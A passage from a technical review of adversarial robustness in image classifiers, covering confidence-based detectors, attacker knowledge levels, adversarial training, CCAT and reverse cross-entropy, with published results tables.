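Kwon and colleagues concede that an informed attacker can exceed T, but argue that the added distortion exposes the image to human inspection and to two other kinds of detector, one based on reconstruction error and the other on probability divergence. *MagNet* (2017) combines both. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on clean examples only. It flags an image if the reconstruction differs greatly from the original, or if the classifier's probabilities for the two differ greatly. If an image passes,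 the classifier labels a reconstructed version, which often restores the correct label.

The MagNet results support the reply when the error is very confident. In tests on CIFAR-10 with κ from 0 to 100, the detectors improved as κ rose, while redrawing restored fewer labels. Combined performance dipped at intermediate values of κ, where neither worked at its best, but the two together handled more than 80% of the attacked images correctly at every setting. However, an attacker who only has to exceed a gap of 0.25 or 2 stays near the bottom of that range, where MagNet's detectors contribute little and the protection comes mainly from redrawing. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that reconstruction error on its own works only if perturbations are large.

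Some detectors become less accurate as the network becomes more confident in its wrong answer. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) tested a detector that examines how an image's neighbours are distributed in the network's activations. It detected about 89% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, but detection tended to fall significantly as κ rose. *ML-LOO* (2019) reports that this detector and two others failed on images made with a mixture of κ values, chosen to give attacked images roughly the same spread of confidence as clean ones. A defender therefore cannot assume that the trade-off in SafetyNet applies to every detector.

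The reply also assumes that the attacker knows about the gap rule but not about the other checks. When an attacker had the same autoencoder as the defender, MagNet's accuracy fell to almost zero in a test that used only the redrawing step. When the defender chose at random among eight autoencoders, accuracy recovered to about 81%, largely because the attacker guessed the right one only an eighth of the time. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten early detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and found that informed attackers could defeat all of them.

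Other defenders have measured how much their own checks hinder an attacker who knows about them. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) describes a detector that flags a picture if the classifier's loss changes too steeply around it. Bahat and colleagues compare the classifier's probabilities for a picture and its mirror image. In one version they first divide the logits by 0.12, which makes the comparison depend mostly on the top few classes.

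| Check | Size without evasion | Size with evasion | Increase | Share that evaded the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness of the loss, CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 161% | 78% |
| Mirror image, ImageNet | 0.75 | 1.64 | 119% | 100% |
| Mirror image with divided logits, ImageNet | 0.75 | 7.54 | 905% | 53% |

The sizes in the first row are median distances, and the others are averages per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale, so only the percentages are comparable. To evade the last check, attackers who wanted a particular wrong label had to make plainly visible changes, and about half of their attacks still got through. When any wrong label would do, the average change was only 1.4 per pixel, which Bahat and colleagues do not consider easy to see.

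These increases are far above the 20% in the linear example. Kalita and Singh's consistency score was hard to evade for a different reason, because the penalty that hid the attack also stopped most labels from changing. Kwon and colleagues are therefore right that another check can make evasion harder, but that check then provides most of the protection. The gap rule makes the attacker enlarge the perturbation only slightly, which will rarely make an invisible perturbation visible to people or detectable by a second detector.

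### Which attackers the rule still stops

Carlini and Wagner distinguish attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of it. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is but does not have the trained detector, and a perfect-knowledge attacker has both. Although Kwon and colleagues call their setting limited-knowledge, their results apply to a zero-knowledge attacker, because the attacks did not take the detector into account.

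The rule is useful against a zero-knowledge attacker who runs a minimal-norm attack with a small κ, and it needs almost no extra computation. It does not stop a zero-knowledge attacker who uses a fixed perturbation budget, because the resulting misclassifications often have high confidence. Tests against zero-knowledge attackers remain common, and all five attacks on Wan and Yang's 2026 detector were of this kind.

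Keeping T secret adds little protection against an attacker who suspects a gap rule. If the detector accepts the original picture, that picture's margin is above T, so a wrong-class margin of the same size is also above T. In the linear case, an attacker who doesn't know T therefore needs at most 100% more perturbation than it takes to change the predicted class. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested a different detector, which measures how far a picture's internal features lie from those of clean pictures, on images that were heavily altered but kept their labels. Attackers who knew only the type of detector evaded it as well as those who knew its parameters.

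The rule offers almost no protection against a perfect-knowledge attacker with no strict limit on perturbation size. Kwon, Ko and Kim (2022) later studied adversarial images without the score pattern that the rule detects, in *Optimized Adversarial Example With Classification Score Pattern Vulnerability Removed*. *AEGIS* (2026) describes attacks that keep confidence high as a significant limitation of confidence-based detectors.

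The rule can still help when the attacker knows T if perturbation size is strictly limited. Suppose margins change by 20 per unit of L2 distance and the attacker cannot exceed a size of 0.5. Without a detector, the attacker can change the label of any picture with a clean margin m below 10. With a threshold of 2, the attacker has to move the margin by m + 2, so the attack succeeds only if m is below 8. The rule therefore protects pictures with clean margins between 8 and 10, but it also flags every clean picture with a margin below 2. Raising T to 10 would stop every attack within the limit, as in the guarantees that hold for any attacker, but it would also flag every clean picture whose label the attacker could have changed without a detector.

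## Training classifiers so that confidence falls under attack

An attacker needs only a slightly larger perturbation to evade the gap rule, because the wrong class's lead usually grows quickly once an image has crossed the decision boundary. That growth rate depends on the network's weights, so a defender can try to train a network whose confidence stays low on attacked images, even when the attacker uses the largest perturbation allowed.

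### Adversarial training

The best-known method, adversarial training, aims to keep the correct label under attack. Lower confidence in the remaining errors is a side effect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images from the fast gradient sign method, and Aleksander Madry and colleagues later used PGD instead. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
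2. Attack each picture within a fixed budget ε, making the loss as high as possible.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, still using the correct labels.
4. Repeat with a new batch, attacking the updated network.

The loss is usually cross-entropy. Lowering it at the worst point an attacker can find also limits the probability that the classifier can assign to any wrong class within the perturbation budget.

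In the four-pixel classifier, this loss can fall without any gain in robustness. At an L-infinity size of 0.20, the wrong class leads by 0.8, with 69% confidence and a loss of 1.17. Dividing all the weights and the constant by 4 cuts the lead to 0.2, the confidence to 55% and the loss to 0.80. But the label still changes at a size of 0.12, and confidence on the clean picture drops from 77% to 57%. A real network can also lower the loss by moving its decision boundary further from the pictures, which makes it more robust. Less confident errors alone don't show that a network separates attacked pictures from clean ones better, because its confidence on clean pictures may have fallen too.

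Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, derived a limit on confident errors. Let ρ be the average loss when every picture is at its worst point within the budget. Then

share of pictures open to an error with confidence p or more ≤ ρ / (−log(1 − p))

If a wrong class has probability p, the correct class has at most 1 − p, so the loss is at least −log(1 − p). By Markov's inequality, if the average loss is ρ, at most a fraction ρ/(−log(1 − p)) of pictures can have a loss that large. With ρ = 0.5, an attacker could cause an error with at least 90% confidence on at most 22% of pictures, an error with at least 99% confidence on at most 11%, and an error of any confidence on at most 72%. A network can therefore keep its average loss within ρ and still make many errors with low confidence.

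The limit requires the true value of ρ for new pictures, and an attack that misses the worst point will underestimate it. This happened in Wu and colleagues' own tests of a CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues had trained against an L-infinity budget of about 0.03. A modified Carlini-Wagner attack of that size found an error with at least 90% confidence for 26 of 300 pictures, compared with 277 of 300 on an ordinary network. From this they estimated that at most 18.7% of pictures had such an error nearby on the adversarially trained network. But PGD with ten random starts found such errors for 29.7% of pictures on the same network at the same size. The earlier estimate had counted every failed search as a picture with no confident error nearby.

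### Rejecting or correcting unconfident predictions

In the PGD test, Wu and colleagues started from 1,000 pictures that the network labelled correctly and searched near each one for the wrong prediction with the highest confidence. They then rejected every prediction with confidence below a threshold.

| L-infinity size | Errors, no rejection | Errors accepted, 90% threshold | Errors accepted, 99% threshold | Clean pictures kept, 90% | Clean pictures kept, 99% |
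|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 90.0% | 76.5% |

At the smallest perturbation size, a confidence threshold of 99% removed every error the attack had found but also rejected 27% of the clean pictures. On an ordinary network, the same threshold only reduced the share of pictures with an accepted error from 99.3% to 98.9%. Near the perturbation size used in training, confidence lost most of its value for detecting errors, even on the adversarially trained network.

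Wu and colleagues also tried to restore the correct label. For each of the ten classes, their method searches near the input picture for the point where that class is most probable, then uses the label of the most confident point. They tested it on 9,000 pictures, each attacked towards a particular wrong label with a budget of 0.010. The attack changed 352 labels. The method corrected 94 of them but made 27 of the 8,648 still-correct predictions wrong, reducing the errors from 352 to 285. The correct label was among the two most confident candidates for 99.4% of the pictures, but choosing between those two was evidently difficult. The attack did not take the correction step into account, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

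### Confidence in robust networks more generally

These results come from one network. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary counterparts on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They attacked the networks with PGD and with Squares, which needs no gradients and makes random changes until the label flips. They measured average confidence in right and wrong predictions, how well confidence separated the two, and calibration error.

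The adversarially trained networks were less confident overall and much less confident in their errors. Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Average calibration error on CIFAR-10 was also much lower after adversarial training:

| Networks | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.674 | 0.681 | 0.664 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.189 | 0.269 | 0.213 |

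The figure for ordinary networks on clean images is too high to be the usual average difference between confidence and accuracy, which can be only about 0.05 for a network that is confident and right about 95% of the time. The paper's formula has an adjustable exponent that can give extra weight to the worst mismatches, which may explain the high values. The values are more useful for comparing the two groups than as absolute errors.

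The ranking results are better evidence than average confidence, because shrinking a network's logits would lower its confidence but hardly change which predictions it is most confident about. Confidence could separate PGD errors from correct predictions on clean images in the adversarially trained networks, but failed completely in ordinary networks. On clean images alone, confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions about equally well in both kinds of network.

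Confidence was almost as useful for detecting errors caused by the Squares attack in ordinary networks as in adversarially trained ones. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained networks are specialised to gradient-based attacks like those used in training. Another possible explanation is that Squares stops when the label flips, which should leave images near the decision boundary, where even an ordinary network has low confidence.

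The network's components also mattered. Confidence was high on correct predictions and low on errors in two networks, one with learned activation functions and one with a pooling layer designed to avoid distortion when it reduces resolution. Grabinski and colleagues call the evidence on activation functions sparse because only one network in their collection used learned ones.

Rejecting low-confidence predictions may help a defender little, even on a robust network. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 both ways and chose confidence thresholds that rejected at most 5% of correct predictions.

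| Training | Pictures | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy on accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 95.36% | 98.40% |
| Ordinary | PGD | 0.22% | 0.18% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 82.67% | 87.39% |
| Adversarial | PGD | 53.58% | 57.23% |

A threshold that rejected exactly 5% of the correct predictions on attacked pictures caught only about 18% of the errors. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by almost 13 percentage points. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that theory predicts this kind of trade-off for linear models.

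The adversarially trained network labelled more than half of the attacked pictures correctly, so a detector that rejected every attacked picture would discard many correct answers. Pang and colleagues therefore argue that a detector should reject pictures the network is likely to mislabel, whether or not someone has altered them.

### Newer evidence on calibration

Later work has not confirmed that adversarial training generally improves calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated 326 ImageNet networks, including 11 matched pairs with and without adversarial training. In these pairs, adversarial training reduced average accuracy from 82% to 74% and raised calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0068. The rise in calibration error is weak evidence of harm because it was significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.2). Across all 326 networks, robustness and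 calibration error were not significantly correlated.

Hesse and colleagues could still reproduce the older finding when they limited the comparison to three older ResNet designs, so the result depends on the choice of networks. In that comparison, the ordinary versions had an average calibration error of 0.272 and the robust versions 0.088, measured on a different scale.

One possible reason is that many newer networks are already underconfident on clean pictures, as Hekler and colleagues found. By lowering confidence, adversarial training would improve the calibration of an overconfident network but worsen that of an underconfident one. Calibration error includes both overconfidence and underconfidence, so the newer result does not contradict the finding that robust networks are less confident in their errors. Cheng, Modi and colleagues propose searching for underconfident cases and adding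 them to training alongside ordinary attacked pictures in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025).

A network can also become too confident during adversarial training. Its accuracy on attacked test pictures often rises sharply after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines as training continues. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) compared the final CIFAR-10 network with the most robust one from the same run. The final network was much more certain of the correct label on attacked training pictures, but this certainty did not carry over to attacked test pictures. The paper's method first adjusts the weights to reduce the spread of the logits on attacked pictures, then creates new attacks and trains on them. In experiments, this consistently improved robustness on new pictures.

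### Lowering confidence as the perturbation grows

Adversarial training teaches a network to predict the correct label with high confidence for perturbations within the training budget, but does not constrain its predictions for larger ones. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argue that networks cannot sensibly extend this confidence to every larger perturbation, so attackers can often find errors just outside the budget. Their method, CCAT, trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. Wu and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, in which the network predicts the correct label close to each image and has low confidence further away.

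For K classes, the target probabilities for an altered picture are

target = λ · (probability 1 on the correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K on every class)

where

λ = (1 − min(1, size/ε))^ρ

The size is the L-infinity size of the perturbation, and the constant ρ, unrelated to the average loss above, sets how quickly the correct label loses its advantage. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the value used in the experiments, the targets are:

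| Size as a share of ε | λ | Target for the correct label | Target for each wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.599 | 63.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 0.349 | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 0.107 | 19.7% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 100% or more | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The target probability for the correct label falls very quickly as the perturbation grows. On CIFAR-10, where ε was 0.03, it is already down to 32% for an image altered by a single 8-bit brightness step.

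Half of each batch is clean pictures with their ordinary labels, so the network also learns to be confident on those. For the other half, the attack maximises the probability of the most likely wrong class. An attack that only lowered the correct class's probability might leave every wrong class below a confidence threshold.

The changing target also avoids a conflict in adversarial training. If two pictures with different labels lie exactly ε apart, adversarial training requires both labels at the same points. In the paper's two-point example, the best classifier then gets the rarer picture wrong. CCAT requires only equal probabilities at distance ε, so a classifier can label both pictures correctly.

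In use, the network rejects any prediction with confidence below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that at least 99% of correctly classified, held-out clean pictures would pass. For SVHN it was about 0.6. They trained only on L-infinity attacks, then tested with several attack methods and many restarts, keeping the most confident error found for each picture. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison could also reject pictures. Every row of the table except the last gives the error rate among accepted predictions.

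| Test | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, size used in training | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L-infinity, larger size | 100% | 11.9% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 | 81.5% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1 | 24.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
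| L0 | 23.9% | 14.8% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Clean, no rejection | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The training perturbations had a size of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other data sets, and the larger perturbations had sizes of 0.4 and 0.06. CCAT did much better against attacks that used norms absent from training, but on CIFAR-10 it had no real advantage against L-infinity attacks.

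CCAT also reduced clean accuracy less than adversarial training did. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 8.3% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. CCAT raised that rate by 1.8 percentage points, and adversarial training raised it by 8.3 points. When low-confidence predictions were rejected, CCAT's clean error rate fell to 6.7%. If the threshold rejected 1% of the correct predictions, it must also have rejected more than a third of the wrong ones.

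The harm to performance on difficult clean pictures is less clear. On CIFAR-10 pictures with blur, noise and similar faults, CCAT had an error rate of 8.5%, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training. But these rates cover only accepted predictions, and a network trained to lose confidence after small changes may have rejected many of the faulty pictures.

### Stronger attacks on CCAT

The original tests gave a hint that CCAT's errors were hard to find rather than absent. On SVHN, the best single attack run against CCAT produced an error rate of 23.6%, and all the runs combined produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%, so one run found nearly all the errors that the combined runs found.

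Chen, Raghuram and colleagues later used a stronger set of L-infinity attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023). They allowed each method to reject 1% of correctly labelled clean pictures on MNIST and 5% on the other data sets. They counted a picture as a failure if the network mislabelled or rejected the clean version, or if an attack made the network mislabel the picture without rejecting it.

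| Data set and L-infinity size | Adversarial training with rejection | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100% | 24.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 53.9% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.5% | 91.2% |

CCAT kept its large advantage on MNIST at the perturbation size above its training budget, but its advantage on SVHN disappeared. On CIFAR-10 it was clearly worse at 8/255. These tests did not include other norms, so the evidence for CCAT's better results on L2, L1 and L0 attacks still comes only from the original study, which used weaker attacks.

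Chen and colleagues also object to treating the rejection of an attacked picture as harmless. A car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over, even though the network could have read the sign correctly. For 99.3% of MNIST test pictures, they found a perturbation of at most 0.02 that made CCAT reject the picture. This happens because CCAT's training formula sets a target confidence of only 55% for the correct label at a perturbation of 0.02.

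If rejecting an image perturbed by up to 5% of the budget counted as a failure, an attacker could make CCAT fail on every CIFAR-10 and SVHN image. That limit is 0.4/255, which is too small a change to store in an 8-bit image, but a full step of 1/255 would probably work as well. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering therefore needs a very small perturbation.

Chen and colleagues propose a different check for an adversarially trained network. It rejects a picture if the defender's own small attack changes the label, much like the first detector in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 work. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Chen and colleagues' check reduced failures to 43.3%, from 50.0% with confidence-based rejection. The result hardly changed when they also penalised rejecting very small perturbations.

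### Reverse cross-entropy

A defender can also train the probabilities of the losing classes, which the gap rule ignores below second place. Ordinary cross-entropy leaves them free to divide the remaining probability in any way. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with reverse cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/(K − 1)) Σᵢ log pᵢ

where the sum leaves out the correct class. Minimising this loss trains the network to give the correct class almost no probability and to divide the rest equally among the others. The defender then reverses the sign of every logit, so the correct class comes first and the others remain nearly equal. Label smoothing, a common technique that mixes some equal probability into the training target, also evens out the losing classes, but it limits confidence in the correct one.

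An attacker normally moves a picture towards one wrong class, which makes the probabilities of the losing classes uneven. If nine losing classes share the remaining probability equally, the entropy of their shares is 2.20, using natural logarithms. If one class has 90% of the remaining probability and the other eight divide the rest equally, the entropy is 0.53. An attacker who had to keep the losing classes equal could reach the decision boundary only where all ten classes tie, at 10% confidence.

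The main detector uses a related score, calculated from z, the list of activations in the last hidden layer:

density = average of exp(−‖zᵢ − z‖²/σ²)

The average is over training pictures with the predicted label, zᵢ is the list of activations for training picture i, and σ sets how quickly a picture's influence fades with distance. A low density means the picture looks unusual for its label. The table gives AUROC values for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10.

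| Attack | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, reverse | Losing-class entropy, ordinary | Losing-class entropy, reverse | Density, ordinary | Density, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.715 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.914 | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| Basic iterative | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.646 | 0.702 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.502 | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.288 | 0.536 | 0.754 | 0.918 |

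Training with reverse cross-entropy barely changed accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 error rate went from 7.13% to 7.02% on ResNet-32 and from 6.49% to 6.60% on ResNet-56. But it did not make confidence useful against attacks that continue well past the boundary. With κ set to 10, the classifier was still more confident on the attacked image than on the clean one in nearly every pair. The improvement came from the classes that were not predicted and from the hidden activations.

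Pang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the density score and tried to make each image at least as typical as the median training picture. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation was about three times as large with reverse cross-entropy as with ordinary training. The altered pictures had visible noise, but 88% of them reached the required density. Their perturbations had an average L2 size of about 0.85, roughly half the maximum possible under the common L-infinity limit of 8/255.
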